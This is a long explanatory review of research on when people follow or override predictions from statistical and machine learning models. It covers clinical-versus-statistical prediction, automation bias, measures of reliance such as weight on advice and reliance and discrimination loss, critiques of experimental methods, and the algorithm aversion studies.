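# When people follow machine learning predictions and when they override them

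## What does it mean to rely on a model, and to rely on it well?

A person relies on a model to the extent that its output influences their decision. A *model* here is any statistical or machine learning system that turns data about a case into a prediction, a score or an answer. Psychologists have compared such systems with human experts since the 1920s. Later researchers have studied what people do when they see a system's output but must still make the decision themselves.

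*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) opens with an admissions officer at a business school who has to forecast how well each applicant will do. The school can also build a model from the records of past students. The model uses information such as an applicant's test scores, work experience and interview rating to estimate the percentile the applicant will reach among classmates. This estimate is the model's *prediction*, and if the officer sees it before deciding, it is also *advice*. Suppose she reads a file and expects the 70th percentile, while the model predicts the 40th. If she enters 40, she has followed the model. If she keeps her 70, she has *overridden* it. If she settles on 55, she has still departed from the model's prediction, but the model has influenced her forecast, which is why researchers often measure reliance by degree.

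*Compliance* means following the output whether or not it is correct. *Trust* is an attitude, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define as the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention may or may not become behaviour. An operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway. So if the officer rates her trust in the model at six out of seven, we still don't know whether she will write 70 or 40. Even if she writes 40, in agreement with the model, she may not have relied on it, since she might have written 40 anyway.

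### Formulas against experts

Whether she ought to move towards the model depends in part on which of them predicts better. The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928. For each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable, without weighting them. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this tally, but they predicted failure much worse and left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests,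 an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared "clinical" prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. After later critics corrected the scoring of one study, the formula had equalled or beaten the person in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, gathered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction.

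That average includes many ties. Grove and Meehl, reporting on the same 136 studies, counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. The formula therefore beat the experts in slightly under half of the studies, but it did at least about as well in nearly all of them. Even the ties reflect poorly on the experts, who had more information than the formula in most of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports a more modest advantage, "somewhat greater accuracy" for the statistical methods.

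How can a crude sum beat a trained person? Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), answers with a division of labour. People are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction. They are bad at adding them up. One applicant has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and a grade average of 3.3; another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would let a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on the other, but few know how far apart applicants usually lie on each, or how well either predicts success. A linear model puts the measures on a common scale and applies fixed weights:

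prediction = w₁ × (GRE score) + w₂ × (grade average) + w₃ × (selectivity of the college)

Dawes tried this on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty later rated. The formula with weights fitted to past outcomes made predictions that correlated .38 with the ratings of students outside the fitting sample. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated .19. Equal weights did best, at .48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students. The committee had already admitted all of them, which narrows the range of its judgements and probably lowers the correlation. All three correlations are low, so neither the formula nor the committee predicted most of the variation in the ratings.

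Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. In a study at the University of Illinois that Dawes describes, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. On average, their predictions correlated .33 with the real grades. Researchers then fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions, which applied that judge's usual weighting the same way every time. These models' predictions correlated .50 with the real grades. Dawes and a colleague also built models with random weights, keeping only the correct sign for each measure, and these reached .51. The judges' particular weights therefore added nothing beyond the correct signs, and their predictions were worse because they did not apply any one policy consistently.

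A formula can also take its weights from outcomes, but this requires enough data. Dawes says it takes 15 or 20 past cases for each variable before fitted weights do better than equal ones. With 90 students and ten measures at Illinois, equal weights predicted better than fitted ones (.60 to .57). In a study of 861 psychiatric patients and eleven test scores, fitted weights were clearly better (.46 to .34).

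Experts are still needed to choose the variables and often to code them. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

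An expert may also know something that the formula leaves out. The admissions officer might read in a letter that an applicant's one bad year was the year a parent was dying. If the model uses only the grade average, she has a good reason to depart from it. But extra knowledge helps only if she saves it for the cases where it matters, and the evidence on whether experts do this is discouraging. Sarbin's counsellors had an interview and several tests in addition to the equation's two variables, and gained nothing from them. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians reliably beat the formula and could not find one among the eight exceptions.

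These comparisons set a formula against a person working without it, so they don't show what the officer should do when she has the model's 40 in front of her. Practitioners have often replied to Meehl that they use both a formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl find this evasive, because when the two disagree, the decision can match only one of them. In practice, the four universities Dawes knew of that used a linear model to select applicants used it only for a first screening and left the final choice to people. Staff at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because, they said, it made obvious errors, although as far as Dawes knew, nobody had ever identified a clinician who did better.

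### Following too much and too little

*Over-reliance* is following a model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of *appropriate reliance* that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They say that merely complying does not qualify, even if the system is very accurate and the decisions turn out well, because the person has not judged whether the advice is correct.

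Engineers saw both errors in cockpits and control rooms before machine learning was widely known. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance *misuse* and neglect *disuse*. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. They used a third term, *abuse*, for managers and designers automating a job without regard to the people left running it. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automatic controllers and losing their benefits.

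Aviation research also produced the term *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking it or despite visible evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aided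 students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. An inflated opinion of the aid doesn't explain why they obeyed, because on average they guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

The participants were students, not pilots, and the joystick task kept them busy. That workload probably matters, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, links complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. But professionals show something similar. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have computer displays for instruments, through simulated flights with comparable traps. Pilots who described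 their decisions afterwards tended to falsely remember signals they had expected to see.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The aid led students to make errors that unaided students hardly ever made, but it still improved their overall accuracy because it helped on far more events than it hurt. The aided group was almost exactly as accurate as the aid, which was right on 88 events, though they could have done better because they also had gauges that never failed.

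### Two different goals

Getting people to follow a model more often and getting them to follow it when it is right are different goals, and a single change can help with one while harming the other. In an invented example, an admissions officer makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 applicants, using a model that is right on 80 of them. The table shows three ways she might behave.

| How the officer behaves | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions overridden (of 20) | Predictions followed in all | Correct decisions |
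|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides freely | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Always defers | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 76 | 12 | 84 | 88 |

The officer who overrides freely is somewhat able to tell wrong predictions from right ones, since she rejects half of the wrong ones and only a quarter of the right ones. But the model is right so much more often than it is wrong that she makes 20 bad overrides and only 10 good ones, so she would do better to stop overriding. In a yes-or-no task where all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong predictions. If the model is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than nineteen times as likely.

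Someone who cannot tell the good predictions from the bad at all does best in such a task by deferring every time. If she overrides 20 of the 100 predictions at random, about 16 of them will have been right, and her score will fall from 80 to 68. Lee and See distinguish the *calibration* of a person's trust, which is how well it matches what the system can do, from its *resolution*, which is how finely it separates the system's stronger performance from its weaker. An officer who knows that the model is right on 80 applicants in 100, but has no idea which 80, is well calibrated and has no resolution. Training that improves only her calibration can bring her to 80 correct decisions at most.

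However, the case for deferring assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful, which few radiologists would say of a missed tumour and a needless second scan. The case is also weaker when the answer is a number, because a person can then move partway toward the model's estimate. If the officer's percentile estimates and the model's are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the average of the two is more accurate on average than the model's estimate alone, as long as her average squared error is less than three times the model's. She doesn't need to know which estimate is closer for any given applicant.

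An officer who always defers to the model is only as accurate as the model. Suppose the school starts to recruit from countries that rarely appear in its past records, and the model's accuracy on the new applicants drops to 55%. Her accuracy on them also drops to 55%, while her rate of compliance stays at 100%.

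## How is reliance measured?

Most experimenters would ask the admissions officer for her answer twice to find out whether she took her 40 from the model or thought of it herself. In a *judge-advisor design*, a person (the "judge") gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The difference between the two estimates shows how far the advice moved the judge.

### Weight on advice

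Suppose someone is estimating the price of a house. Her first estimate is $500,000, the model's is $700,000, and her final estimate is $600,000. The advice was $200,000 away and she moved $100,000 towards it. Her *weight on advice* is the share of the distance that she covered:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = 100,000 / 200,000 = 0.5

If she had kept her $500,000, the weight would be 0, and if she had adopted the model's $700,000, it would be 1. The name makes sense once the formula is rearranged, with *w* for the weight:

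final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

Her final answer is an average of the two estimates, and *w* is the advice's share in it.

The formula works poorly in a few situations. If she moves away from the model's advice, to $450,000, her weight is −0.25. Researchers usually record this as 0, which slightly raises the average. If the advice is close to her first estimate, a small change can produce a misleadingly large weight. With advice of $510,000, for example, a final estimate of $520,000 gives a weight of 2. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure the advice's effect, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident.

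A meta-analysis of advice-taking in general, covering 129 data sets and 17,296 participants, found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimates towards the advice. They moved 48% of the way towards advisers whom the experimenters had described as good, 37% towards those described in neutral terms, and still 32% towards those described as poor. The usual benchmark is 50%, because a simple average is the best way to combine two estimates that are equally accurate and have independent errors. By that standard, people give too much weight to their own estimates, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

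The baseline also varies with the task. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. So a weight of 0.5 on a model's stock forecast doesn't show that people find models especially persuasive. To show that, an experimenter needs to give a second group the same advice from another source.

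Nor is a high weight good in itself. If the true price of the house is $690,000, moving to $600,000 cuts the person's error from $190,000 to $90,000. If it is $480,000, the same move raises her error from $20,000 to $120,000. Over many houses, if both sets of estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best constant weight is

w = (person's average squared error) / (person's average squared error + model's average squared error)

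If her average squared error is four times the model's, she should give the advice a weight of 0.8, so her weight of 0.5 is too low. If hers is a quarter of the model's, the weight should be 0.2.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Yes-or-no predictions need a different measure because people can't move partway from one answer to the other. The procedure is much the same. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, identified the features the explanation had highlighted to prove they had read it, and answered again.

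If the person's first answer and the model's prediction differ in such a task, exactly one of them is right. The person can keep her answer or switch, so there are four possible outcomes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues base their measure on these outcomes in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The table applies the measure to 100 invented applicants, of whom the officer alone would judge 70 correctly and the model alone 80. It assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with her.

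| First answer and prediction | Cases | What the officer does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps her answer in 8 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | Switches in 15 | 79 |

The eight cases in which she rejects a correct prediction are under-reliance, and the three in which she gives up a correct answer for a wrong prediction are over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates:

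correct advice adopted = 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

wrong advice resisted = 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%

They call these *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. Someone who always knew when to switch would score 100% on both. Both measures leave out the other 70 cases because a person who agreed with the model from the start may have relied on it or on her own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also points out (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025).

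Simpler measures don't show this. The officer's final answers match the model's in 85 of the 100 cases, but that overstates her reliance because her first answers already matched in 70. The *switch rate* is better because it covers only the 30 cases where her first answer differed from the model's. She switches in 15 of them, or 50%. But the rate doesn't measure whether she was right to switch. A colleague with the same first answers might switch in 10 of the 20 cases where only the model is right and in 5 of the 10 where only the model is wrong. He would have the same agreement and switch rate as the officer but make 75 correct decisions to her 79. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes researchers for often conflating how much people rely on a model with how good their decisions are.

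Studies define "over-reliance" in several ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used what they call the traditional view, in which any wrong prediction that matches the final answer counts as over-reliance. By that count the officer over-relies on 13 of the model's 20 wrong predictions (65%), although in ten of those cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the model. Another ten studies used the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues, by which she over-relies in 3 cases out of 10 (30%). The formula in the review's own appendix divides those 3 cases by all 30 disagreements and gives 10%. Under-reliance also depends on the definition. She rejects 8 correct predictions, which is 10% of the model's 80 correct predictions but 40% of the 20 that she needed. The traditional count makes her seem far too trusting, while the two rates make her seem slightly too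 stubborn. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check the denominator of each percentage.

The two rates also have to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose the 16 reviews for the experiment so that it was right on only half. The 100 participants who saw predictions without explanations adopted 29.59% of the correct advice and resisted 71.87% of the wrong advice, which means they followed about 28% of the wrong advice. They switched about equally often whether the model was right or wrong, so there is very little sign that they could tell the difference. The researchers, however, read the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

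Each participant's rates are also noisy. Participants judged 16 reviews each and were right a little over half the time on their own, so each rate is based on roughly four cases.

Some researchers measure reliance with a single score, the share of cases in which people follow correct advice or override wrong advice. If the model is usually right, people can raise this score just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

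### The effect of asking first

Weight on advice, the switch rate and the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues require people to answer once before they see the prediction, and this can change what they do next. People who have already given an answer may defend it, while people who see the prediction together with the case may never form their own view. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with advice from a language model, asks participants to answer before and after seeing the advice, to imitate a student who tries a problem before turning to a chatbot. It argues that showing the advice immediately makes people less engaged and can inflate over-reliance.

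Experiments that compared the two procedures have not all produced the same result. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the findings less often than those who saw them from the start. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants followed the advice less, whether it was right or wrong, when it appeared only after a first answer that contradicted it.

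*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 300 online participants predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, with a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction immediately.

Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the two-answer procedure. A hospital that shows doctors a model's output next to the scan cannot assume that they will rely on the model as much as participants in those studies did. The doctors will probably follow it more, but the result from Spillner and colleagues makes even that uncertain.

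### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The officer in the table gets 79 decisions right, one fewer than the model alone. She would do slightly better by following the model every time, which suggests she relies on it too little. Yet by the traditional count she has 13 cases of over-reliance and only 8 of under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a measure that removes it in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

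They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she ends up with the model's answer, given that it differed from her own:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = prediction | prediction ≠ first answer)

For the officer this is 15/30, or 50%. Guo and colleagues then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the same first answer and the same prediction. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible, and always picks the better bet. Suppose for simplicity that the visible facts always reveal which of the two is right. The comparison then uses four scores:

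- The *baseline* is 80, the score of the better of the two alone.
- The *benchmark* is 90, which the rational decision-maker reaches by following the model in exactly the 20 disagreements where it is right.
- The *benchmark at the officer's own reliance level* is 85. Here the rational decision-maker may follow the model only 15 times, as she did, but chooses the best 15.
- The officer's actual score is 79.

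The distance from 90 down to 79 now splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of the 10 points that separate the benchmark from the baseline:

reliance loss = (90 − 85) / 10 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (85 − 79) / 10 = 0.6

She loses five correct decisions because she follows the model too rarely and six because she follows it in the wrong cases. Her colleague who scored 75 has the same reliance loss, but his discrimination loss is 1.0. Someone who always follows the model scores 80 and has no discrimination loss, because they never choose which predictions to follow. All of their loss comes from following the model too often.

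In their framework, Guo and colleagues also judge a decision by what the person could have known. If a prediction is 90% likely to be right and her own answer is 10% likely to be right, she should follow the prediction. The methods above would record over-reliance in the one case in ten where the prediction is wrong, but Guo and colleagues would not, because following it was still the better choice. They also weigh mistakes by expected loss, so choosing the wrong source counts for little when both were about equally likely to be right.

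A reanalysis of an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test found that participants had followed the model slightly too often, as the original researchers suspected, but that this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would have barely helped. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, asking participants for their own answer before showing them the model's prediction reduced the loss from following the model too often or too rarely (reliance loss), but slightly increased the loss from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

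The benchmark is hard to estimate. In the example, it would be 80 rather than 90 if nothing visible distinguished the cases where the model is wrong, and nobody could blame the officer for failing to tell them apart. With hotel reviews or exam questions, almost every case is unique, so the data don't show how often the model is right in similar cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated each outcome as if a perfect reasoner could have foreseen it, which overstates what people could have achieved. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which understates it, and reached the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to someone who settles on $600,000. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether a person misjudged the model or herself.

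### Questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust a model is much easier than measuring their behaviour, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings such as confidence, trust or usefulness. They included only studies that also measured behaviour, so their review cannot show how many researchers use questionnaires alone. They conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a model appropriately.

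Self-reported ratings partly predict reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was .425, which accounts for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reported trust and reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

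Trust ratings don't always match behaviour, partly because behaviour also depends on other things, such as the risk of the decision and a person's confidence in their own answer. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw no explanations gave the AI an average trust score of 4.45 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, but rejected about 70% of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. Participants in that experiment and in Spillner's rated their trust once, after the last case. However the question is worded, a single rating of the whole system can't show whether a person trusted it more in the cases where it was right.

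### How good are the experiments?

In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were lay people or crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through websites that pay small amounts for short online tasks. The studies averaged about 309 participants. In almost half of them, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. These samples are reasonable for studying the general public, but they are weak evidence about radiologists or judges, whose knowledge makes them better able to recognize a wrong prediction and who face more serious consequences if they accept one.

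About a third of the studies used simulated predictions instead of a real model. Spillner and colleagues said they simulated theirs because even simple models predicted dropout with over 95% accuracy, which would have left participants little to correct. They wanted an AI about as accurate as the participants, so they made its answers wrong in four of the 15 cases, chosen at random. A real model tends to err in particular kinds of cases, which people can learn to watch for. Schemmer and colleagues note that random errors have no such pattern, so experiments that use them may underestimate how well people could learn to catch a model's errors.

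Participants may not know what the researchers want from them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants in at least one condition the information they needed to work out the best decision, such as how the researchers would score their answers and how the predictions related to outcomes. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. Her decision was a mistake only if, given the forecast and the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella, leaving it at home was the better choice.

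Jason Collins read hundreds of papers on people and AI while looking for ideas to use in financial decision-making. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), he compares the field with psychology before its replication crisis, when a large project reproduced only 36% of published findings. Psychologists responded by preregistering their studies. They publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Collins found almost no preregistration in research on people and AI, and fewer than 10% of the papers he read had open data. When he asked researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day. Most of these were economists or management researchers. Most of the others never answered. The big computing conferences encourage authors to share materials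 but do not require it.

These figures are Collins's impression, given in a blog post, and he did not sample papers systematically. But his argument about replication doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Many of these experiments use a custom model and custom software, so repeating one without the original materials takes a lot of work, and Collins expects few people to try. He suggests that readers change their minds only slightly in response to any single result until there are independent, preregistered replications.

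Some researchers do preregister their studies. Kokje and colleagues preregistered all three of their face-matching experiments. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, preregistered an online experiment with 900 participants on how people react to a run of predictions from an AI, a human or a random source. Von Felten and colleagues also preregistered their study, in which people diagnosed diseases with an AI's help, but it had only 46 participants, and preregistration cannot make up for a small sample. Their public plan does let readers see what changed afterwards. The researchers say that they added one variable to the analysis and left some of the planned hypotheses out of the paper.

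Open data can also change how researchers interpret an old experiment. Guo and colleagues needed the original team's data to show that the main problem in the law school experiment was that participants followed the model on the wrong questions, rather than too often.

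## Do people abandon a model after seeing it err?

In some experiments people abandon a model after seeing it err, and in others they forgive it as readily as they would a person. The idea that they abandon it comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who found in 2015 that people turned away from a model after watching it make mistakes. They called this *algorithm aversion*, but researchers now often use the term for any tendency to choose a person's judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate.

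### The 2015 experiments

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's business school read the files of real MBA students and predicted each student's percentile among classmates. The experimenters told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model that used the same information, then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group watched the model predict 15 practice cases and saw the true result after each. Another made its own predictions for 15 cases and saw the true results. A third saw the results alongside both its own predictions and the model's, and a control group had no practice.

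All participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for ten more students. They made one choice for all ten, and each prediction within five percentiles of the truth would earn $1.

In two further studies, 410 and 1,036 online participants instead ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. Participants had either ten practice cases or none, then bet on a single prediction.

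The model was better at both tasks. Its predictions for the MBA students correlated .53 with the real outcomes, while the participants' predictions correlated .16. For the airline rankings the correlations were .92 and .69. The model missed by about 22 percentiles on average in the MBA task, against 27 for the participants, and by about 4 ranks in the airline task, against 8. Two sets of teaching notes, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, recount the participants' choices from the original data:

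| Practice before the bet | Chose the model, MBA task (361 people) | Chose the model, airline task (1,036 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54% |
| Saw only their own predictions | 63% | 60% |
| Saw only the model's predictions | 26% | 44% |
| Saw both | 23% | 42% |

Most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, although in the airline task the majority was slim. Seeing their own errors did not noticeably change their choice. People who cite this work as proof that the public dislikes algorithms leave out these results, which are in the upper half of the table.

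Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. In the MBA task, participants without practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. Participants' confidence in their own predictions differed much less, from 2.70 without practice to 2.47 after seeing only their own results. In all four studies that compared the groups, watching the model reliably lowered confidence in it, while watching the human reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one.

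Pride in their own judgement doesn't fully explain why people choose a model less often after seeing it perform. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and those of an earlier participant, and those who had seen the model perform still chose it less often. However, they were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than participants in the first study had been to bet on it against themselves.

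The size of the effect varied a lot. Seeing the model perform cut the share who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the MBA task, but by only about 15 in the large airline study. In the smaller airline study, participants who had seen the model outperform them did not choose it reliably less often than people who had never seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues report that similar studies they had run earlier also gave some weaker results. They say they ran the large airline study to make sure the finding was not due to chance, and the finding held up.

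### Were the participants wrong to lose confidence?

People who lost confidence in the model after watching it were partly right, since their beliefs about its accuracy became more realistic. In the MBA task, people without practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched it guessed 28%. The actual rate, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, was about 18%. In the large airline study, people without practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched it expected about 15. It got 6 right.

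The researchers' explanation is that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's, but the answers to this last question give it little support. In the same study, participants with no practice expected to get 17 states exactly right themselves, while those who had seen their own results expected to get 8. Proportionally, this drop was as steep as the drop in their estimates for the model.

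People who saw only the model's errors also had no record of their own performance to compare with the model's. Those who saw both made the clearest mistake. Across the five studies, 83% of them saw the model do better in the practice cases, yet they were still among the people least likely to choose it. In the MBA task, their mistake is partly excusable because the difference was easy to miss. The participants' own predictions came within five percentiles about 14% of the time, so in 15 practice cases a typical person would have seen roughly three predictions that close from the model and two of their own. The difference was much easier to see in the airline task, where the model made only about half as much error as the participants, but 58% of those who saw both still bet on themselves.

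### Perfection, learning and convention

In every group in the airline studies, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to predict a state's rank perfectly. Even among those who thought so, fewer chose the model if they had seen it perform (55%) than if they had not (63%). These findings contradict an old explanation for why people reject models, which is that they insist on a perfect prediction and think only a person could make one.

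The evidence only partly fits another version of the idea, that people expect near-perfection from machines and are shocked when they don't get it. The guess of 30 states out of 50 was inflated, but participants' expectations of themselves were just as unrealistic, so high expectations of the model can't by themselves explain why they turned to their own predictions.

Another explanation is that people think a machine will go on making the same mistake, while a person will learn from it. Participants in the 2015 studies did rate humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested this explanation in seven preregistered online studies. In one, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to evaluate a stranger's personality. The researchers gave no details about the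 psychologist and varied what they disclosed about the algorithm:

- With no information about the algorithm, 27% chose it.
- When they read that 80% of its evaluations had been correct, 50% chose it.
- When they read that its record had risen from 60% to 80% during its first year, 66% chose it.

The rise from 50% to 66% could reflect the algorithm's accuracy rather than the effect of learning, because the improving record also describes a better algorithm. The record listed 60% correct for the first three months, 70% for the first six and 80% for the first year. If the cases were spread evenly over the year, the algorithm must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half, which is a good reason to prefer it to one that is right 80% of the time, whatever one believes about machines and learning.

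A later study in the series largely avoids this problem. Participants rated whether they would prefer an art curator or an algorithm to pick a picture for them, from 0 (the curator) to 100 (the algorithm). Some read that 65% of the algorithm's picks over two years had sold. Others read that the share sold had risen from 55% to 65%, which is a worse record overall. The average rating was still higher for the improving algorithm, 48 against 41, although both averages were below the neutral midpoint of 50.

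The label alone can also affect whether people use an algorithm. When Reich and colleagues asked people whether they or an algorithm should estimate the quality of an artwork, 44% chose the algorithm when it was called an "algorithm" and 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants and real incentives, in which people similarly used algorithms more for financial and health tasks when the algorithms had a "learning" label.

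These studies show that people doubt whether algorithms can learn, and that easing this doubt makes algorithms more attractive. They don't show that the doubt causes people to abandon a model after it errs, because Reich's participants only read summaries and never watched an algorithm make an error. Reading that the algorithm was wrong 20% of the time made them more likely to choose it than having no information about it. Without information, 27% chose the algorithm. Reich and colleagues call this a conceptual replication of the 2015 result, but in 2015 most participants without information chose the model.

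*Watch Me Improve* (2021) comes closer to testing how people react to seeing an adviser err, since its participants saw their adviser's performance over time. They relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. Once they were familiar with an adviser that erred, they relied on humans and algorithms differently, but this difference disappeared if the adviser visibly improved.

People may also judge a method more harshly when it is unusual. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 1,199 online participants one of two invented cases. In one, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, and the officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30 students who had failed to graduate. Some participants read that human officers were the conventional choice because they had done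 the job for ten years, most of the field used them and the system depended on them. The others read the same about algorithms.

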